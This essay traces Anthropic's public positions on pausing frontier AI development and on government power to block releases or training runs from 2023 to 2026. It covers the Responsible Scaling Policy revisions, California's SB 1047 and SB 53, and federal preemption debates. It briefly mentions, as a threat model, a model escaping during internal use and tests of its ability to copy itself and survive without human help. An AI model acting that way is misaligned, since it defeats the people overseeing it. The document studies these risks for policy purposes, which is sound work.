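# Anthropic's position on government power to intervene in frontier AI development

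## Anthropic's promise to pause itself, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic is an American company whose Claude models are among the most capable AI systems in existence, which the industry calls frontier models. Since 2023 it has taken public positions on when the development of frontier models should stop and who should be able to stop it. It first promised to pause its own development if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it withdrew the unconditional form of that promise, arguing that one developer's pause achieves little if rivals continue.

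### Forms of government intervention

Governments can intervene in frontier AI development in five main ways, which differ in how early the state acts and how much it can prevent. A disclosure law requires developers to publish their safety rules and test results, or to report accidents, but otherwise leaves them free to proceed. The threat of fines or lawsuits after harm gives developers a reason to take care. The other three options are forms of pre-harm enforcement, meaning that the state can act before any damage occurs. The mildest is for a regulator or court to penalise a developer that has skipped a required precaution. A government with more power can block a release, either by keeping a finished model from customers or by ordering the company to withdraw it. A government with the most power can stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model.

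Blocking a release and stopping a training run both keep a model off the market. But if only the release is blocked, the developer can still use the model inside the company, which is known as internal deployment, and a thief can still copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who thinks the danger begins before release would therefore consider a ban on release too late.

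### The Senate testimony of July 2023

Amodei set out an early version of his views on 25 July 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) first explained why anyone so worried about AI would build it. He cited its benefits and the need for powerful models in safety research, and argued that if the United States gave the technology up, it would pass to adversaries. Anthropic returned to this last argument in most of what it later wrote about pausing.

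Amodei's main worry was that AI could help people cause biological harm. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI models could supply the hard-to-find steps involved. The models of 2023 could supply some of them, but unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that within two or three years, models might be able to supply them all.

Amodei therefore asked for a "testing and auditing regime", comparing AI models to cars and aeroplanes. Developers would test new models at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, giving priority to national security risks. The White House had just obtained voluntary promises of testing from several companies, but Amodei wanted legislation to make the tests compulsory and require that models "pass according to certain standards before deployment". Under that wording, a model that failed could not be deployed. In his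 spoken statement, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he was just as firm and added that the testers should include third parties and the government's national security experts.

Amodei was less definite about training. He wanted the mid-training tests so that developers could deal with dangers "before training progresses too far", but he named no authority that could order a training run to stop. He accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development and said "this may be a necessary outcome". He proposed as overseer the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency that does not ordinarily police companies, and conceded that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. The testimony amounts to support for a power to block releases, which is a stronger position than the company took a year later in its letters on California's bill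 SB 1047, where it objected to enforcement before harm.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Congress did not create such a regime. Two months after the hearing, Anthropic adopted its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level specified the safeguards needed for models that posed a given degree of danger.

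| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for training and storing it | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for instance) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Testing for signs of ASL-3; security against opportunistic thieves | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, published model descriptions |
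| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or acts autonomously at a low level | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; testing for signs of ASL-4 | Expert testers must fail to extract catastrophic help; automated detection of misuse, inside the company too |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic first trained an ASL-3 model | Left undefined | Left undefined |

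Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It separated safeguards into two columns because some dangers arise when people use a model and others arise from merely possessing it. The company listed theft of the model by someone seeking weapons of mass destruction, and a model's escape during internal use, as dangers of possession.

Capability tests decided when a model moved up a level. Anthropic promised to run them every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same ability without any improvement in methods. For autonomy, the ASL-3 threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic intended the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below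 the level it considered dangerous. A model that just missed the threshold could grow at most fourfold before the next test, so it would be tested again before reaching that level.

If the safeguards for the higher level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not, it would pause the run and investigate. If the alarm proved false, the company would improve the test, formally revise the policy, and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already reached that level, staff would lock down the weights immediately and senior executives would consider deleting them.

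Anthropic made the general commitment near the front of the document. It promised to stop scaling for a time, hold back new models, or do both, if its progress in scaling ever outran its ability to follow the safety procedures of the relevant level. It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, whether from more computation or better algorithms. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said it was adopting the whole policy unilaterally.

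Anthropic made all the decisions itself, and no regulator, court or customer had any role in ordering a pause. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversaw the policy's execution and reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board. The board could change the rules after consulting the trust, but did not need its consent. Later versions specified that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) provided for a yearly outside review, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

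Anthropic also wrote an exception into the first version. It could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

### Revisions up to 2025, and whether a run ever stopped

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first major rewrite, repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it loosened the related rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, and it dropped the sixfold margin because, the company said, the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. An early ability to replicate autonomously now prompted further study instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In the same update,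 recorded in its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted small breaches of the first version. One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain had not been built to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the breaches posed minimal risk, and it amended several of the rules it had broken. Its candour deserves credit, but the episode also shows that under self-enforcement, the party that breaks a rule decides how much the breach matters and what the rule should say next.

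Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped the promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, was the last to contain the old commitment to pause. Under it, Anthropic would pause training if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security and the company did not yet have that security. It would not have to pause training because safeguards on the model's use were missing. The company could also adopt interim measures that gave equivalent assurance, and it expected to need harsher steps, such as withdrawing a model or deleting its weights, only rarely.

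Eight days later Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not yet determined whether the model needed them, but its rules required the stronger protection for any model it could not safely place below a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparations for future models that began when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still fell under ASL-2. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the measures included a filter against misuse and limits on outbound traffic that would make the weights harder to steal. Version 2.2 had meanwhile narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a mass of users getting around the safeguards was a more likely route to a biological or chemical attack than an employee stealing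 the model. One post that month criticized the company under the title *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

There is no sign that the commitment ever stopped a training run. In May 2025 the safeguards were ready when the model was, so the condition for a pause did not arise. Anthropic's log, which runs from 2023 to May 2026 and includes those minor breaches, lists no halted run, although the company might have paused briefly without announcing it. In November 2026 Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks, but the commitment had ended by then. One can read this record as a success, since the prospect of a pause gave staff a reason to finish the safeguards on time, and Anthropic has described the policy's effect in similar terms. But it also means that Anthropic had never had to give up a model to keep the promise.

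On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had the risks of misaligned models under control. The next threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Under version 2.2 of its policy, reaching it would have required security good enough to stop theft by states, which Anthropic was still treating as a subject for "moonshot" research.

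### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect two weeks after that announcement. It dropped the company's commitment to keep its models' risk at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, and with it the requirement to stop training or withhold a model whenever the safeguards for a new level were missing. Anthropic also stopped setting fixed lists of safeguards for future levels, which it had come to consider too rigid.

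Anthropic replaced them with two sets of standards. One consists of measures that it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do. The other is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also added a published roadmap of safety goals, which it said were "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

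Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show that their own risks are contained, it will delay until it can do the same. It has not promised to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case most people have in mind when they talk about an AI race.

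The company's reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society comes from all frontier developers together, so each one's sensible choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence policy. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

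Readers complained that the new text seemed to rule out pausing, and Anthropic amended it in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains the amended wording in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, which states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. Anthropic says the amendment clarified the policy without changing it much. Any company is free to stop its own work, so the sentence mainly states Anthropic's intent. The intervening versions strengthened oversight slightly by allowing the trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and requiring it to approve the reviewer.

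### The charge of a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was among the sharpest critics of the change. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". In a companion post, he summed up the new rule as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did it first. In the press, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) listed the weakening of the safety pledge among the company's contradictions that year.

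Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, responded in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He granted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. But he wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

The texts support him only in part. A footnote in version 2.2 does warn that if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. The emergency clause of 2023 was much narrower: it referred to a rogue state and imminent catastrophe. Even the footnote described a response to something a rival had done or was about to do, whereas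 in February 2026 the company gave up the commitment in advance.

Anthropic had called the pause commitment unilateral, which does not help the defence either. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, likewise describes the original as a commitment to pause development and deployment when mitigations were inadequate. Commenters on the forum version of Karnofsky's post argued over whether earlier talk of delaying "if needed" had meant pausing while others continued. One thought it would be strange to read in an unstated exception for competitors who did not delay, which seems right. The company had kept the right to change its mind and did so through the proper procedure, but people who took the promise at face value had not misread it.

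The dispute resumed in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main complaint was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited the February decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Amodei defended the company's record in general terms in an essay dated the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He admitted to "many mistakes" but maintained that "our track record validates the overall strategy", and said that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

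He meant the strategy he calls the Race to the Top, in which a company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. Other leading developers followed Anthropic with their own safety frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on them, which is evidence that the strategy works. But if one company's example is that influential, it should also work in the other direction. A company that drops a commitment because rivals might not match it gives those rivals a reason not to try, and the collective action argument from February doesn't account for this effect.

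### From a company's pause to a government's

Anthropic's reason for abandoning the promise applies to a company acting alone. If every developer had to stop at the same point, careful developers would not lose ground to careless ones, which could no longer set the pace. The argument therefore favours a rule that binds everyone, and Anthropic partly said so. In the 2025 footnote, it promised to press the US government for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. In version 3.0, it wrote that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations was probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. National regulation was one form this could take. Anthropic did not say what should happen to a developer whose argument fails.

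The same reasoning also supports making every developer pay for the harm it causes or publish its tests, so it doesn't by itself justify a power to pause. The case for pausing also requires the premise that some harms come too early or are too large for a later penalty to help. Anthropic supplied that premise in 2023, when it listed dangers that come from merely possessing a model. If a thief can take a model before its release, or the model can escape while staff are using it, a lawsuit or a ban on sale will come too late. Together, the 2023 policy and the 2026 argument make a reasonable case for a government power over training.

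The strength of this case depends on the government's reach. American law does not bind a laboratory in China, and a country that pauses alone faces the same problem that Anthropic described for a company. Amodei recognized this in 2023, when he told the Senate that controls on the supply of chips would give the United States "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". In November 2026 he still called a general pause of AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. On this view, a national power to stop a training run makes most sense while the country is far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down, or has an agreement with them.

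The other difficulty is knowing when to use the power to intervene. Anthropic gave up fixed triggers partly because it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous, and it warned that one party's idea of a sound risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A regulator would know less about the models than the company does and would have to rely on judgement, which risks error or favouritism. Leaving the judgement to the company also has a drawback, because under version 3.4 Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases on whether it may go ahead.

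## Deterrence and disclosure instead of advance control, 2024 and 2025

A year after Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory testing, California's legislature was close to passing a bill, SB 1047, that would require something similar. Anthropic declined to support the bill as written. It wanted the state to give up most of its proposed powers to act before a catastrophe and instead hold developers liable afterwards. In 2025 the company asked for even less government intervention and backed laws that mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing.

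### SB 1047 in July 2024

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The version of 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From 2027, a new state agency could change the FLOP thresholds but not the $100 million threshold.

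Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model committing crimes with little human supervision; and other similarly serious harms.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and any use of the model and of the copies the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, much like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. It had to name the tests and results that would show this,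 in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and describe when the developer would shut the model down. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor.

The new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certifications, issue guidance and standards, and advise the attorney general on possible violations. Developers would have to consider its guidance but would not have to follow it.

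The attorney general could seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if it harmed no one. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation, so a developer whose model had just passed the $100 million threshold risked $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order changes to a model, a full shutdown or the model's deletion. The court could do so only if the model had already injured someone, damaged property or been involved in theft, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety. Because a full shutdown included training, the bill contained a narrow emergency power to stop a training run. The bill did not require developers to get permission to train or release anything. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which examined a slightly earlier draft,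 stressed that the bill created no licensing regime.

### Anthropic's demands

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company agreed that private firms lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that frontier developers should have safety plans and be honest about them. It objected to letting the state judge those plans before anything had gone wrong.

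Its main reason was that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and applying it to a product launch for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". The company thought a state agency with no experience building frontier models would probably do worse and could lock the whole industry into poor practices. The agency might also use its vague mandate to pursue a political agenda.

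Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own plan, and the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents. If shortcomings in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse, and so owes the public a duty to try. It also argued that fear of liability would lead developers to look for the most effective precautions, which they were better placed to find than the state.

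The letter left some room for enforcement before harm occurred. The state could act against a developer that failed to write, publish or implement a plan, or that lied about it. It could also act against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", though Anthropic did not specify what the state could order in such cases.

Anthropic promised its support only if the legislature accepted all its amendments. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the bill that the California Legislature (2024) passed at the end of August.

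| Anthropic's request | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm only for a missing, unpublished or unimplemented plan, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Partly: fines on developers only after harm or with an imminent threat, but court orders available for any violation |
| After a catastrophe, the quality of the plan to count in judging whether the developer took "reasonable care" | Yes, along with how faithfully the developer followed the plan and how it compared with rivals' plans |
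| No Frontier Model Division; an existing agency could raise the thresholds for coverage | Partly: no division, but a board remained and the existing agency also gained power over audits |
| No rules on uniform pricing of computing and AI models | Yes |
| No duty on cloud companies to check customers who buy large amounts of computing | No |
| Whistleblower protection only for direct employees, and only for reports of false statements or breaches of the plan | No |
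| Less exacting demands for precise, repeatable tests | Partly: less detail before training, but developers had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests |
| Clear permission for outsiders to test a model that has not yet passed its tests | Yes, through an exemption for evaluation |
| No criminal penalties or references to perjury | Yes: an ordinary signed statement replaced the certification under penalty of perjury |
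| No liability for authorised military or intelligence use, and no catch-all category of critical harm | Mostly no: the catch-all stayed, with an exemption only where the rules conflicted with a federal contract |
| A published, redacted plan in place of filing with the division | Mostly: the attorney general could still demand the full text |
| Fine-tuned models covered only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: a $10 million threshold |
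| Secure storage of a few copies of a dangerous model's weights as a remedy, in place of deletion | Partly: no mention of either remedy |
| Fifteen days to report a safety incident | No: still 72 hours |

Some of the changes in the final bill made it stricter. The July text had allowed court orders only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat, and the final text dropped that condition. It also extended the ban on models with an unreasonable risk from commercial or public use to all use, including internal deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to block the release or internal use of a dangerous model before it harmed anyone. Compulsory audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028.

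### The August letter and the veto

Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, after the main amendments. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for, and said that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company now expected compliance costs to be manageable. It valued the requirement that developers publish their safety plans truthfully, and the link between a plan's quality and the developer's liability.

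Anthropic's remaining worries again concerned enforcement before harm. It called the attorney general's power to seek court orders "still a vector for overreach", and it worried that auditors, bound by state rules, might end up checking minor matters instead of safety. It urged the state to use these powers with restraint. Anthropic neither plainly endorsed the bill nor asked Newsom to veto it, but on balance it had accepted a bill that allowed a court to block a model.

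In the letter, Anthropic also objected to prescriptive rules only for the time being. It wrote that such rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had established good practices, as they do for cars and aircraft. But it also thought that serious misuse of AI models might be possible in as little as one to three years. If the shorter estimate in each range proved right, serious misuse would become possible a year before prescriptive rules made sense.

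The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, for reasons largely different from Anthropic's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He was closer to Wiener than to Anthropic on the timing of enforcement, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

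### The limits of deterrence

Liability works best when the company responsible can pay for the damage. An AI catastrophe might cost far more than any developer owns, and once the damage exceeds what the company has, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Suppose an accident would do $200 billion of damage and the developer has $20 billion to lose. A precaution that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to the public but saves the company only $200 million in expected liability. If the precaution costs $1 billion, a company that considers only its own losses will not take it. SB 1047 would have let courts look past corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying, but that would have helped only if other parts of the group had money.

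Anthropic's August letter mentioned two possible supplements, insurance regulation and private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would make more money available, and an insurer would have good reason to inspect a developer's precautions before covering it. But the insurer would then be judging the developer's safety plan before any harm had occurred, with the same shortage of established standards that Anthropic thought made the state unfit to do so.

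A penalty also cannot undo a catastrophe, which is why Anthropic's own policy had required safeguards in advance. In the July letter, the company suggested that deterrence should appeal to sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in "at their own peril". This is a weak point in the proposal, because the public would bear much of the harm, and the developers who take the risk least seriously will be the least afraid of being sued over it.

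The argument about ignorance is stronger. Crouse (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that eight members of Congress from California made a version of it when they opposed the bill. They argued that federal agencies were still working out how to test AI models, so it was too early for a state to require standardised tests. Amodei returned to the point in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he explained his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly seen the problem in its own rules. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, he argued, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. When this happens, a company can rewrite a voluntary policy much more easily than a legislature can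 rewrite a law.

This experience deserves weight because few organisations had tried to run such a policy. It counts most against a statute that prescribes technical precautions. SB 1047 mostly did not do that, even as it stood in July, because developers wrote their own plans and the agency's guidance was advisory. Anthropic had more reason to worry about the vague standard of "reasonable assurance", since the state could have fined a developer for falling short of it when nobody could say what it required. Liability doesn't remove that difficulty, because after a catastrophe a court would still have to decide whether the developer's plan had met best practice, although it would know what had gone wrong.

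A regulator may not know how to make a model safe, but it can still have the power to stop a developer when a test result or a theft shows that a particular model is dangerous. Anthropic conceded this by making an exception for imminent catastrophic risks. The decision is harder when the danger is serious but the evidence is not yet clear, and in 2024 the company preferred to leave such decisions to developers.

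### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable" and believed he had met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. When the bill reached the governor, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, quoted him calling it a light-touch measure that turned the largest companies' existing promises into law.

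Others thought the company had damaged the bill. *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, counted looser legal liability among the changes Anthropic had recommended. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That was roughly true of fines, the main threat to a developer in the July version, but the attorney general could still sue for a court order before a catastrophe.

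Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI criticised the amendments from the opposite side and still opposed the bill. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he called them "more about optics than substance" and said they were meant to appease a few leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers.

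Anthropic weakened the bill in the respect it cared about most: a developer with an inadequate plan would no longer have faced a fine until the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat. In one way the amended bill was even milder than Anthropic's own proposal, which would have let the state enforce the duty to publish a plan without any such threat. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could have sought only a court order in that case. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to lawmakers with concerns about the bill, and Anthropic's qualified approval gave Wiener an answer to the charge that no frontier developer could accept it. It is impossible to know whether the July version would have passed without the amendments.

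After the veto, Wiener criticized the governor. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that the industry's voluntary promises are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". Less than a year and a half later, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, which supports his claim.

### The moratorium fight of 2025

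In 2025 the dispute moved to Washington, where Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei attacked the ban in a *New York Times* article on 5 June. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" (LeadingAge Ohio, *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation*, 2025) and warned that without a clear plan for a federal response it would bring "the worst of both worlds". His main point was the speed of the technology, which he wrote might fundamentally change the world within two years, while "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

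Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, made the ban a top priority, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, but it collapsed during the debate, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Blackburn had objected that the provision would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, so the vote is weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models in particular.

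Amodei was defending the states' right to legislate. A ban would have stopped states from requiring published safety plans or blocking dangerous models. He did not ask Congress or the states for a power to halt development. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he wanted federal transparency rules for AI companies instead of the freeze. In the version he described in 2026, developers would have to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. The public and researchers would then see risks as they emerged, and lawmakers could use that evidence to write narrower and better rules later.

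His position also allowed for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Anthropic preferred national rules to a patchwork of state ones, but it objected to removing the state rules without replacing them. In its 2026 proposals, the company addressed the terms on which federal rules could replace state ones.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Congress did not adopt the transparency standard, and Anthropic turned back to the states. In September 2025 it became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, Wiener's successor to the vetoed SB 1047, KQED reported. Anthropic said that it would have preferred federal action but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the new bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it blamed for the trouble over SB 1047.

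Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish reports on their models, according to the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. It also sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and imposes civil penalties for violations. It gives the state no power to block a release or stop a training run.

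The legislature had softened the bill through amendments. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which listed Anthropic among the supporters, recorded a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Amendments also excused false statements that developers made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, as Anthropic had wanted in 2024. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, but would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The public would therefore learn less about the stage of development at which some of the dangers in Anthropic's 2023 policy arise.

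SB 53 also lacks the rule on liability for catastrophes that was central to Anthropic's case in 2024. In the August letter, the company warned that disclosure alone would let developers "declare very weak safety and security practices" with little to fear except public disapproval, and it called for stronger incentives as well. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is a weak incentive for a company that spends over $100 million on training a model. Supporting the law made sense as a first step, but the law did not meet the standard Anthropic had set a year earlier.

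Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act, which Amodei groups with SB 53 and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, as transparency legislation that the company helped to pass. In the June 2026 essay, he gave two reasons for this strategy. The first was that disclosure was the right policy while the shape of the risks remained unclear. The second was political; he wrote that such measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible" when most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. To the extent that the political reason is true, Anthropic's support for disclosure laws in 2025 reflected what it thought legislatures would pass, and is poor evidence of how much power it believed a government should have.

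## Asking for power to block releases, June to October 2026

In June 2026 Amodei concluded that disclosure laws were no longer enough and asked that the government be given the power to block the release of dangerous models. Days later the Trump administration used export controls to force two new Anthropic models off the market, and the company objected to how it did so. By October Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would have made blocking a model much harder than its June proposal would have.

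### Why disclosure was no longer enough

Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier models could endanger banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that biological risks might soon follow and that serious risks from models acting autonomously "may not be far behind".

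Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough to justify the targeted laws that disclosure was meant to prepare for. The timing roughly matched the forecast in Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom. But only the cyber risk had been demonstrated, by Mythos Preview. Amodei was still predicting the others, much as he had in 2023. The case for a power to block releases over those other risks rests on acting before they are demonstrated. Anthropic could equally have made that argument in 2024, when it opposed most enforcement before harm.

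As in his Senate testimony, Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed. He proposed basing regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft. Frontier models would have to be tested and audited, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short. He added that models might one day be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aeroplanes, which could call for harsher measures, but he did not want to propose those yet.

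Anthropic had its own interests at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was preparing to go public while Congress negotiated over preemption, and concluded that it was trying to set the terms of the debate.

### The Advanced AI Framework

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which makes recommendations mainly for the federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, but the financial tests would exempt many smaller companies. A start-up that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP while earning $100 million a year and spending $600 million on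 research would be exempt, even if the model were dangerous. Anthropic conceded that dangerous models might become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on a model's abilities might then make more sense.

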